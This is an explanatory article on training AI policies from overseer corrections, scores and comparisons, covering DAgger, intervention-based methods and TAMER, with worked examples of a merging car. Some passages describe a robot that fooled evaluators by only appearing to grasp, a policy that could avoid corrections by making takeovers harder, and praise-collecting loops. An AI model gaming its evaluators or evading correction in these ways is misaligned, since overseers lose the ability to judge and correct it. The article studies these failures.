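# Training an AI policy from an overseer's corrective feedback

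## What does it mean to train a policy from an overseer's corrections?

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action a system could take in a given situation. In current AI the rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve those probabilities. One way to find the right adjustments is to use corrective feedback from an overseer, who may be a person, a group or another AI system. The overseer looks at what the policy does and responds, for example by pointing out a mistake or saying that the last attempt was better. A training algorithm then turns this feedback into a change in the parameters.

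The idea applies to robot arms and cars as well as chatbots. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. One version of the idea, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had become the central method for finetuning leading language models by 2023, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

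As an example, a self-driving car is travelling in the slow lane of a motorway while another car comes down the slip road. The two will reach the merge at about the same time. The self-driving car can hold its place, which forces the other driver to fit in behind, or yield and let the other driver in ahead. It holds with probability p and yields with probability 1 − p. A supervisor in the passenger seat corrects it. Real driving involves far more than two actions, but we use two so that we can do the arithmetic by hand.

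### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error. The state s is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. At the merge, it includes the positions and speeds of both cars, the remaining length of slip road, and the wet surface. The action a is what the policy picks. The policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, so at the merge π(hold | s) = p.

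Each action brings a reward r, a single number for how good that step was. The return adds up the rewards from now on and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state is the return to expect from it if the policy goes on acting as it does now, V(s) = E[G | s], where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The action-value Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a] is the return to expect after one particular action, with the policy back in charge afterwards. The advantage is the gap between them:

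A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose holding has an expected return of 6, yielding has an expected return of 9, and the car currently holds with probability 0.8. The value of the state is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6. Holding then has an advantage of 6 − 6.6 = −0.6, and yielding has an advantage of 9 − 6.6 = +2.4. Advantages depend on the policy as well as the action. If the car already yielded every time, the value of the state would be 9 and yielding would have an advantage of zero, even though it would still be the best action.

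The last definition is the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters θ so that the expected return J rises:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The factor ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which action a becomes more likely. In training, the policy acts, and an update then makes actions that did better than average more likely and those that did worse less likely. The change is larger when an action's advantage is further from zero. This update is averaged over the states and actions that the current policy produces, so the training is called on-policy.

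### Why designers use an overseer

All of this requires someone to specify a reward, which is easy for chess but harder for a merge. An engineer might give points for progress, subtract a large penalty for a collision and a smaller one for hard braking, and then have to decide how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid frightening one driver on the slip road. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat a hand-written reward as one more piece of evidence about what a person wants, rather than as a definition of it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, stating that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem.

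OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. They spent two hours writing a reward formula, which multiplied backward rotation by a weighted sum of height and two other measured quantities, and the robot learned to flip, but awkwardly. They also tried having a person watch pairs of short video clips and pick the one closer to a backflip. About 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour, produced a more graceful flip, while the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours in the background. The demonstration covers only one simulated task, and the developers themselves judged which flip looked better. Still, it shows why this kind of feedback is useful, since most people can recognise a backflip but very few could write a formula for one.

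The overseer also doesn't need to be able to do the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey, argues for scoring mainly on the grounds that trainers can usually tell good behaviour from bad even when they find a task too hard to demonstrate.

### What an overseer can convey

An overseer can give a policy instructive or evaluative feedback. Instructive feedback tells the policy what it should have done, regardless of which action it took. Evaluative feedback rates the action the policy took but doesn't show whether a better one was available, so the policy has to try the alternatives to find out. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), another survey, makes the same distinction and adds that a correction always implies a judgement of the action taken, since nobody corrects an action they think was right.

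The simplest instruction is a replacement action. If the supervisor takes the wheel and slows down, this is also an intervention, because it happens while the car is acting. The training algorithm learns that the car should yield in this state, but not why, or how serious the mistake was. The supervisor may have yielded because the other driver was going too fast to stop, or because they let everyone in, and these reasons lead to different behaviour at the next merge. Replacing actions also takes effort and requires an overseer who can drive. Casper and colleagues consider the effort and the dependence on skill to be the main drawbacks of corrections.

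How much a replacement conveys depends partly on how the algorithm interprets it. Jeon and colleagues model every kind of feedback as a person's choice from a set of options, with better options more likely to be chosen. If the set contains everything a driver could have done, the supervisor's manoeuvre counts as better than all the alternatives. If it contains only what the car was doing and what the supervisor did instead, the replacement shows only that the supervisor's action was better than the car's. Nobody observes the set, so the algorithm's designer has to guess it, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference about what the supervisor wants.

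A supervisor who doesn't take the wheel may be satisfied with the car's driving, or may just be distracted. Metz and colleagues note that an algorithm can treat the lack of feedback as silent agreement.

An overseer can also give only the direction in which an action should change, which is less informative than giving the right action. For example, a car can brake at any point on a continuous scale, and an overseer who can't name the right deceleration can still say "slower". *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) defines this kind of correction as a vector of length one in the space of actions, pointing the way the action should move. Because the length is fixed, the correction doesn't specify how far to move. The designer has to choose that distance, and if it is too large, the car will brake for a gap it could have driven through.

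The most common way to evaluate a single action is to score it, for example with a thumbs down or 3 out of 10. Scores are easy to give but hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues report that people calibrate numerical scores poorly, that different people use the scale differently, and that the order in which people see the examples affects their scores. If the algorithm treats praise as a reward to collect, the policy can learn to repeat a cycle of actions that keeps earning praise. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite cases of this and argue for instead reading a score as a comment on behaviour, roughly "that was good" or "that was bad".

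Comparisons avoid the problem of the scale. The supervisor watches two recordings, one in which the car holds and one in which it yields, and picks the better. This choice doesn't record how strong the preference is, and Casper and colleagues give an example in which that omission leads a policy to choose the worse type of action. Actions of type A always look worth 1 to the evaluator. Actions of type B are worth 10 in the 40% of cases where the evaluator notices their merit, and look worth 0 in the other 60%. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a policy trained on them will choose A. A comparison also gives no information about anything the two options share. If both recordings end with the car safely on the motorway, the supervisor's choice between them provides no evidence that arriving safely matters.

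Written criticism can include the reason for a correction, which the other signals lack. "You should have let her in, she was running out of road" is both an evaluation and an instruction, and it applies to the next merge as well as this one. But reward is assigned to behaviour, so training on a sentence requires some way to connect its words to the courses of action they allow or rule out. Jeon and colleagues treat "Do not go over the water" as standing for the whole set of routes that fit it. That works for a robot crossing a small grid, but it is harder to define how little road must be left before a driver is "running out of road".

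There is little evidence that any one kind of feedback is best. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in ten simulated environments, such as a highway merge, from six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections. Descriptions, which gave an average score to a cluster of similar situations and actions, generally did best, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. But software generated all the feedback from a reward the experimenters already knew. The results therefore provide evidence about how much a learner can extract from each format when the feedback is computed, but very little about which format people give well.

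### Two updates by hand

We can see what a correction does to the car by giving its policy a single parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A larger θ makes the car more likely to hold, and p = 0.8 corresponds to θ = 1.386. The step size, which sets how far one piece of feedback moves θ, is 1.

The car holds, and the supervisor takes over and yields. The usual way to learn from a replacement action is to treat it as the right answer and make it more probable. Here that means gradient ascent on log(1 − p), the log-probability of yielding, where p is the probability of holding. The gradient with respect to θ is −p, or −0.8, so a step of size 1 lowers θ from 1.386 to 0.586 and p from 0.80 to 0.64.

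Now suppose the supervisor doesn't touch the wheel and instead scores the hold −1. MacGlashan and colleagues use the policy gradient with the trainer's feedback f in place of the advantage, so θ changes by f · ∇ log π(a | s). For holding, the gradient is 1 − p, or 0.2, so θ falls by 0.2 to 1.186 and p falls to 0.77.

The same disapproval moved the policy much less as a score than as a replacement. The policy already holds four times out of five, so one more example of holding, whether rewarded or penalised, changes it less than an example of yielding would. If the car had yielded and earned a +1, the policy would have changed exactly as it did with the replacement. But the car yields only one time in five, so the supervisor has to wait for the chance to give that score. If the car could also take a third action, such as changing lanes, a score of −1 for holding would not show which alternative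 the supervisor preferred. In the standard way of setting up such a policy, the −1 would push up both alternatives, and push harder on whichever the car already favoured.

The zero point of the scale matters too. If the supervisor marks out of ten and gives the hold a 6, and the algorithm uses the 6 as it stands, θ rises by 1.2 and p jumps to 0.93, although yielding would have earned a 9. Over many merges the error averages out, because the rare yields lower θ by much more: the average change in θ is −0.48, which is the right direction. But the update from any single merge can be badly wrong. The advantage is useful in practice because it avoids this error: subtracting the value of the state, 6.6, turns the 6 into −0.6, and p moves to 0.78. MacGlashan and colleagues show that feedback equal to Q or to the advantage would lead the policy, in the long run, to at least a local optimum, though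 a real supervisor computes neither.

### Three assumptions

Both updates rely on the overseer judging well. A supervisor who misread the gap would move p just as far as one who read it correctly. In the same work as the backflip, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by drawing lines into the scene to help evaluators see depth, but not every case has such a fix. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

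Training from corrections also assumes that the policy won't learn to avoid corrections without behaving better. The car can reduce the number of corrections by merging better, but also by holding its place until the supervisor no longer has time to reach the wheel. If the late hold never receives a −1, an algorithm that learns only from the scores will treat it as good. This can happen even if the supervisor's judgement is faultless, because the policy's behaviour affects whether the supervisor gives a correction.

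The remaining assumption is that the rest of the world stays the same when the policy changes. Reinforcement learning normally assumes this, because in its standard model, the Markov decision process, the chance of each next state depends on the current state and the chosen action, not on p. For a single merge, then, the 6 for holding and the 9 for yielding stay fixed while training changes p. But if a whole fleet of these cars comes to yield at nearly every merge, commuters will find out and push in where they used to wait. The 6 and the 9 came from drivers facing a car that held four times out of five, so they may no longer be accurate. Each correction could be right about its own merge and the fleet could still end up worse off than before training. Problems in which the outcome depends on the policy itself as well as on the action are called Newcomblike decision processes.

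## How does a policy learn when the overseer replaces its actions?

The simplest way to use an overseer who can do the task is to record them doing it. For example, we could record a person driving on a motorway for many hours, then use supervised learning to train a policy that gives a high probability to the driver's action in each recorded state. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. It often works for short tasks but fails over long ones, even if the policy copies the driver almost perfectly.

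A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded state shows the car there. If the cloned policy steers slightly too far left once, the car ends up somewhere the driver never went, and no recording shows how to get back. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from the recorded states. This is usually called compounding error.

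### How quickly errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) put limits on the damage in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Write C(π) for the expected total cost of a policy π, π* for the overseer's own policy, and ε for the chance that π disagrees with the overseer, averaged over the states that the overseer visits. A cloned policy then satisfies

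C(π) ≤ C(π*) + T²ε

The square arises because the policy has T chances to leave the overseer's path, and each departure can spoil up to T steps. The bound must hold whatever happens after a mistake, even if the car never recovers.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the excess cost is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100. Some tasks come within about a factor of two of this bound. Suppose the first mistake is irreversible and every step from then on costs 1. The chance that the mistake has happened by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, and summing this over all 100 steps gives an expected cost of 4.9. Over 200 steps, the same policy would have an expected cost of 18.8, nearly four times as much for a task twice as long.

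Now suppose that each mistake adds a penalty of 1 and the car immediately returns to the driver's path. The expected total penalty over 100 steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The error rate hasn't changed, so the difference between 4.9 and 0.1 comes entirely from what happens after a mistake.

Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to get closer to the lower figure. Its bound is

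C(π) ≤ C(π*) + uTε

plus a term that shrinks as training goes on. Here ε is an error rate on the states that the policies bring about during training, instead of on the overseer's states. The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the overseer acts from then on. If putting a mistake right never costs more than 1, then u = 1, and the excess for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 is at most 0.1. If it can cost 5, the excess is at most 0.5. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to 10. DAgger teaches a policy to recover, so it can't help where recovery is impossible.

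### DAgger step by step

1. The overseer demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy acts. In early rounds the overseer may share control, acting at each step with some probability that falls towards zero over the rounds.
3. The overseer goes through the states that came up and gives the action they would have taken in each.
4. The algorithm adds these states and actions to all the data from earlier rounds.
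5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.
6. After the last round, the designer keeps whichever policy did best in testing.

If the first policy drifts left, the driver labels those states "steer right", and the next policy has examples of how to recover. That policy will drift in other ways, and the next round of labels covers those.

Keeping the old data matters for the proof as well as in practice. Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game in which each round brings a new batch of states, and the current policy's loss measures its disagreement with the overseer on them. If the measure of disagreement meets certain conditions, retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret strategy, meaning that the average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the series must do as well as the average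 on the states it reaches itself. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The ε in this bound is the error rate of that best policy in hindsight, and it may well be higher than the cloned policy's. A network that can copy ordinary lane-keeping with an error rate of 0.001 will find it harder to copy data that also include drifts and near misses. If ε rose to 0.01, the DAgger bound with u = 1 would be 1 instead of 0.1, still a tenth of the cloning bound. Both bounds compare the policy with the overseer, so a policy trained by a poor driver can meet them and still drive poorly.

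The same mismatch occurs when language models train on text they didn't generate. Distillation on a model's own outputs, discussed later, is meant to address it.

### Stepping in only when needed

DAgger is demanding for the overseer, who has to label every state and say how far they would turn the wheel without feeling the car respond. In *HG-DAgger* (2019), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues let the overseer drive instead. The policy drives until the overseer sees a need to take over, the overseer drives until things look safe, and only the overseer's driving goes into the training data.

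This is easier for the overseer, but the training states no longer come from the policy alone. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write the behaviour that results as a mixture:

π′ = g · π_h + (1 − g) · π

Here π_h is the overseer's policy and g is the probability, given the last few moments, that the overseer is in control. If the overseer always takes over once the car has drifted 30 centimetres, the training data contains no states with 50 centimetres of drift. The policy may then first encounter such a state when no overseer is there to correct it.

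In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), software decides when a human operator takes over from the policy. The policy controls a two-armed robot and proposes its movements in short chunks. Five times a second, the software finds moments in earlier successful runs when the camera images were similar, and measures how much the proposed movements differ from what the robot did then. If the images or the movements match poorly twice in a row, the operator gets control. The policy keeps proposing movements while the operator is in control, and takes over again once two proposals in a row match well.

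Tang and Zhi used this system to test whether a policy learns more from targeted corrections than from extra demonstrations. They trained a starting policy on 30 full demonstrations of each of seven tasks, such as folding a towel or sorting wooden plants into a box. They then either added ten more full demonstrations or ran two rounds of corrections, keeping only corrections from successful runs. The policy learned from both demonstrations and corrections by behaviour cloning. Each success rate below averages 25 unassisted runs on each task.

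| Training data | Extra operator time per task | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | none | 30.9% |
| plus ten more demonstrations | 466 s | 56.0% |
| plus corrections, operator decides when | 180 s | 68.6% |
| plus corrections, software decides when | 123 s | 80.0% |

Corrections timed by the software beat the extra demonstrations on all seven tasks, with about a quarter of the operator's time, while corrections timed by the operator beat the demonstrations on only four. Tang and Zhi suggest that operators kept control for too long after a recovery, which filled the data with driving the policy could already do. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. The newest corrections also made up a third of the training examples in each round, far more than their share of the recorded time, so some of the gain may come from the weighting.

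Results depend heavily on how the software decides when to call the operator. In a separate test on opening a box lid, the experimenters moved the box by five centimetres in ten runs and left it alone in ten others. AutoIntervene called the operator every time the policy failed and never when it was succeeding. A monitor adapted from an earlier method, LazyDAgger, caught 40% of the failures and interrupted 80% of the undisturbed runs.

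### Three readings of a takeover

In the merging example, the supervisor takes the wheel and yields. A designer can treat this as a demonstration of the right action, as a preference for yielding over what the car was about to do, or as a penalty for getting into a position where the supervisor had to step in.

DAgger, HG-DAgger and AutoIntervene all treat a correction as the right action and train the policy to copy it. This assumes that the overseer acts close to optimally in that state and that corrections are consistent. Good corrections can still be inconsistent. When another car is merging, for example, one overseer might slow down to let it in, and another might speed up to get clear of it. Either action works, but a policy that averages the two will keep its speed and arrive at the merge alongside the other car.

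The preference reading is weaker. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, fit a value function V so that the corrected movement scores higher than the movement it replaced. The probability that the overseer prefers the correction is

P = Φ((V(corrected) − V(planned)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and σ sets how noisy the overseer's choices are. The correction only has to be better than the alternative, so a clumsy rescue still counts as useful evidence. However, the overseer has to guess correctly what the policy was about to do, and the algorithm has to know it too. That is easy for a robot that plans its whole path in advance but hard for a policy that picks each action as it goes.

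In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2024) treat a takeover as a penalty. The policy gets a negative reward at the moment of a takeover and zero otherwise, and reinforcement learning trains it to behave in ways that lead to fewer takeovers. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *UniIntervene++* that this drops the assumption that the overseer's actions are nearly optimal. A passenger who can't drive well could still train the car this way if they can tell when it is in trouble. But the method depends entirely on when the passenger steps in. They have to be more likely to take over when the policy is doing worse, and to leave the car alone only when its driving is acceptable. The policy could also reduce its penalties by making takeovers harder, and whether policies learn to do this is a question for later.

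All three readings make holding less likely, but they differ in how they affect actions that neither the car nor the overseer took. Suppose the car can also change lanes, and that it holds with probability 0.8 and yields or changes lanes with probability 0.1 each. Copying, repeated often enough, makes yielding almost certain and lane changes very unlikely, even if changing lanes was the best response. The preference ranks yielding above holding but leaves open whether changing lanes is better than both. A penalty of −1 for holding, with the same step size of 1 as before, lowers the probability of holding to 0.75 and raises the other two to 0.13 each.

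### How good are real corrections?

The case for copying corrections depends on their quality, which Teegavarapu and colleagues measured. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and took over whenever they thought it was failing or making no progress. Humans controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded across the 24 runs.

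The researchers judged these steps using action-values, Q*, from a separate reference policy they trained for each task. The robot earned a reward only for finishing, so an action that leads to success in n steps has a value proportional to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking logarithms turns a ratio of values into a ratio of times, n(s, a) / n(s, a*), where a* is the reference policy's action. A score of 1 means the action is as fast as the reference, and 2 means finishing takes twice as long.

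Corrections scored 3.16 on average and ordinary demonstrations scored 1.91. In about 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal than it was when the person took over. Corrections tended to improve on the robot's own choice, but not reliably. Depending on the participant, the human action had the higher value in 52% to 70% of cases.

The corrections also differed from the actions that the final policy preferred in the same states, and the policy's actions had higher values. Since both people and policies succeeded roughly 70 to 80% of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute much of the difference in actions to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A person who sees only the robot's current movement can't tell which approach it is developing, and may keep correcting it towards another.

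The exact scores warrant caution. The reference values come from a trained model and may be unreliable in the awkward states where people take over. Participants also steered the simulated arm with a hand controller that couldn't rotate the gripper. But the comparison with demonstrations is informative, because taking over in the middle of a failing movement is probably harder than starting from rest.

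Copying corrections worked well in AutoIntervene, which seems to conflict with this result, but the conditions were different. Tang and Zhi threw away corrections from failed runs. Their operator held a pair of control arms that had been moving in step with the robot's, so there was no jump when the operator took over. Their policy also started from 30 full demonstrations, so it already had a way of doing the task that its operators could recognise and continue, while the robot in the *Q-OIL* study was still working out its own way by trial and error.

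### What the timing of a correction reveals

How to read a takeover as a penalty depends on why people step in when they do. The *Q-OIL* data suggest that people react to poor progress over several steps rather than to a single bad action, so the last action before a takeover may not deserve the blame. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not someone was about to intervene, but its progress over the preceding steps was worse before a takeover. A simple model that makes intervention likely when the robot has lost ground over the last nine steps caught 61% of the human interventions in new data, compared with 45% for a model based on the latest action. However, people had intervened in only 18% of the cases where the progress model predicted it, so much of their timing remains unexplained.

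Reinforcement learning can penalize actions that came before the overseer's takeover. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 at the takeover counts as 0.99⁹ = 0.91 for an action nine steps earlier, which is enough to discourage the action that caused the trouble. But the harmless actions in between receive almost the same penalty, so the algorithm needs many takeovers to distinguish them from the harmful one.

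Two studies looked at timing more closely, using the same 120 participants, who watched a robot arm put shaped blocks into matching holes. The robot followed fixed paths, some wrong or inefficient, but participants believed they were teaching it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections to test whether knowing when a person stepped in helps software infer where that person wants the block to go.

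When the software had only the start of a correction, meaning where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first pushed, combining this with the correction's timing gave better estimates than using either alone. The exception was when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. By then the gripper was usually near the target, and its position was enough. Timing also added nothing once the software had the point where the person let go, since people generally let go close to the intended hole. Timing may therefore be most useful for helping a robot respond while a correction is still under way.

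Wang and colleagues also found that a model using seven features of the robot's motion predicted takeovers better than one using only path efficiency. They cite an earlier analysis of the same experiment, which found that people stepped in sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. This complicates treating takeovers as penalties, because a policy could receive more penalties as it improves.

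The preference study by Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from the same experiment, leaving out the latest ones. It learned one value function by comparing corrected movements with the planned movements they replaced, and another by assuming that the value of the robot's behaviour falls step by step until someone intervenes. In the comparison used to choose between models, the step-by-step comparisons with planned movements estimated the goal better, with a KL divergence of 0.07 against 0.16 (zero is a perfect match). The falling-value model better predicted how soon a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.2. Shuffling the recent values made most models worse at this prediction, which again suggests that people react to how things are going over several steps.

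A person's actions after taking over mostly show what they want, while the events leading up to the takeover mostly show when they lose patience. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't train a robot on either signal, so it isn't yet known whether using both would reduce the number of corrections a policy needs.

### Using corrections to guide exploration

Even when corrections are often poor, a policy can use them to learn which parts of the task are worth trying. The HIL-SERL system (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works roughly this way. It stores each corrected step in both the general record of the robot's experience and a separate collection of demonstrations, and trains on equal amounts of data from each. The policy learns from the rewards that follow a correction rather than by copying the overseer, so a correction that doesn't lead to reward gets a low value.

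Replacing a policy's actions can take a lot of human effort. In five real tasks run by Lin and colleagues, HIL-SERL reached 84% success, but with a human intervention rate of 54% during training. Their own system, which uses software to choose among the policy, a return to a demonstrated path and a scripted program, reached 90% success with a human intervention rate below 1%. It also regularly makes the policy act without help, because a policy that is always corrected in time gives little evidence of what it can do alone.

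Q-OIL, the training method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on their findings, pushes the policy harder towards corrected behaviour by adding a small bonus to the reward for every step under human control. Done carelessly, this would backfire. Getting stuck leads to a rescue, and a rescue earns the bonus, so getting stuck would gain value. With their bonus of 0.025 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a rescue lasting 20 steps would be worth 0.46, nearly half as much as a reward of 1 for finishing the task. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value. One uses only the task reward, and the other uses

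r + bonus + γ · Q_task(next state, next action)

The policy chooses actions using the second estimate, but future value is always calculated from the first. The bonus therefore makes the policy favor a correction without directly making it favor the situations that led to it. The bonus's effect disappears as interventions become rare.

In tests with people, this worked better than copying alone. Four participants trained simulated robots with six methods on two tasks, and Q-OIL outperformed HG-DAgger, RLIF and HIL-SERL. On a real two-armed robot putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL succeeded in half of its 30 attempts, while a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning never succeeded. Q-OIL also includes a small term for copying corrections, so it isn't pure guidance. That term sped up learning on the longer simulated task.

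Another test in simulation varied the quality of the overseer. Copying methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive when the software overseer always succeeded, but they fell behind Q-OIL as the overseer got worse. The gap was largest with the weakest overseers, which succeeded only about half the time. This is the most direct evidence on when to copy the overseer, although the test was simulated and was run by the developers of one of the competing methods.

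Corrections can also be reliable in some respects and not in others. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that human corrections to a phone-charging robot varied about three times as much in one joint of the arm as in another. Their method predicts both the likely correction and its spread σ for each dimension of the action, and limits how far the policy can stray:

ρ = average over dimensions of ((policy's action − predicted correction) / σ)²

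With a threefold difference in σ, the same deviation counts nine times as much in the most consistent joint. The policy therefore has to stay close to what people do with that joint, while the task reward has more influence over the others. BEE averaged 91% success over three real tasks and one simulated task. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained the policy directly on the raw corrections, it did worse, especially at hanging up a snack packet, where the starting policy had never succeeded.

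An overseer can guide a policy without naming the right action. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a model on directions such as "more to the left" and used it to adjust a policy's actions in every second practice run. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 such directions cut the training needed by about a third. Achieving the same reduction with ratings of single actions took five times as many labels. Software gave the feedback in these experiments, so they provide little evidence of how accurate people's directions would be.

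### When to copy a correction

Copying the overseer's actions makes sense when the overseer can reliably finish the task from states where the policy gets stuck, using methods compatible with what the policy already does. Both conditions are more likely to hold if the policy was first trained on demonstrations from the same people. Discarding corrections from failed runs also removes some of the bad examples. When overseers are clumsy or disagree about how to do the task, the policy should use their corrections only to guide exploration, perhaps while weakly imitating whatever they do consistently.

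But guidance only works if there is a way to tell good outcomes from bad without the overseer. Q-OIL, HIL-SERL and BEE all learn from a task reward, which is easy to define for tasks like putting a peg in a hole. A motorway merge has no such check, and designers use an overseer because one is hard to write. Without a task reward, a designer can train the policy to copy overseers who drive well, provided they agree on when to yield. If no skilled driver is available, the corrections are too poor to copy and there is no reward to filter them, so the overseer's judgement of what the car did is a better training signal.

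## How does a policy learn from scores and comparisons?

Scores and comparisons don't include an action for the policy to copy, so the training algorithm needs a rule for updating the policy from them. Designers have treated scores as reward to maximize, as labels for recent actions, and as estimates of the advantage. The same +1 can change the policy in different ways depending on the rule.

### Scores as reward

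The most obvious rule is to use each score as the reward r and train the policy to maximise its return, but this can produce the praise-collecting cycles mentioned earlier.

Suppose the car has to reach its exit, which ends the drive. The supervisor gives 10 points for taking the exit and, along the way, an average of 0.5 points per step for smooth lane changes. A car that changes lanes forever collects

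0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this total is 50, so the best policy is to drive past the exit and keep changing lanes. With γ = 0.9, it is 5, and taking the exit is worth more. Without discounting, the total is infinite and exceeds any finite reward for arriving.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. It arises because people are generous with praise. In earlier experiments with two simple computer tasks, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total. One task was to get a simulated car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth between two hills. Knox and Stone fitted a model to the scores of each of the 19 people who taught this task, then trained new policies to maximise the predicted scores.

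Without discounting, all 19 policies failed to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result. With γ = 0.99, 18 failed. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise without discounting than when only the next score counted, so the algorithm was achieving its objective. Knox and Stone watched five of the undiscounted policies, and all five went round in circles. However, the trainers had originally scored a program that chose actions based only on the next score, and they might have given different scores to one that planned ahead.

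Heavier discounting avoids many of these cycles but makes the policy short-sighted. Most earlier projects used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, and at 0.7 a consequence ten steps away counts for less than 3% of its full value. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) instead tried not treating the goal as the end of the task. If a new drive starts as soon as the car takes its exit, the car can keep earning praise after it arrives. This reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes solved it, but generous praise caused trouble again when the algorithm concentrated its updates on states near the current one.

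### Scores as labels for actions

The TAMER framework avoids reward cycles by ignoring future scores altogether. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer has already thought about an action's consequences, so the score is a direct label on recent behaviour. TAMER fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score for each action in each state. When a score h arrives, the algorithm computes the error

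h − Ĥ(s, a)

and adjusts the function to reduce it. The policy then takes whichever action has the highest predicted score. If the trainer gives no score, nothing changes, because they may have stopped paying attention.

At the exit, TAMER predicts a score of 10 for leaving and 0.5 for another lane change, so the car leaves. In many tasks, TAMER needs no separate method of exploring. For example, if the car keeps holding its place and the supervisor keeps scoring that −1, the predicted score for holding eventually falls below the one for yielding, and the car tries yielding.

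People also take time to react, so a score may refer to something that happened several actions ago. In the valley task, the policy acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone spread each score evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. An action that fell entirely within this period received 0.15 / 0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

TAMER learned quickly from human scores but didn't reach the highest level of play. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. The best automatic methods could clear hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games.

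TAMER depends on the trainer looking ahead. If the trainer scores only how comfortable the last second felt, TAMER will favour a comfortable action that leads to a collision. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) simulated a trainer who gave only immediate rewards on a ten-by-ten grid, and TAMER did badly. The paper also cites behavioural evidence that people don't typically score this way, which makes the failure less worrying in practice.

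Another weakness is that TAMER treats the size of a score as a target for its prediction. Suppose several quick rewards add up to 5 and raise the prediction for staying put to 5, while the prediction for moving forward is 3. A single +1 for staying is now 4 below the prediction. If the update closes 60% of this gap, the prediction for staying falls to 2.6, which is below 3, so the praise for staying makes the robot move forward. MacGlashan and colleagues reliably produced this effect on a wheeled robot. They taught it to stay when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed, but after one more reward for staying, it drove forward.

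### The virtual dog experiment

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a policy improves, though they hadn't tested this. If they are right, the same action can earn praise early on and criticism later, so a score isn't a fixed label for an action. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue could also explain that.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether the sign of the feedback changes too. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green squares. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this from earlier training, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took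 the shortest route that avoided them.

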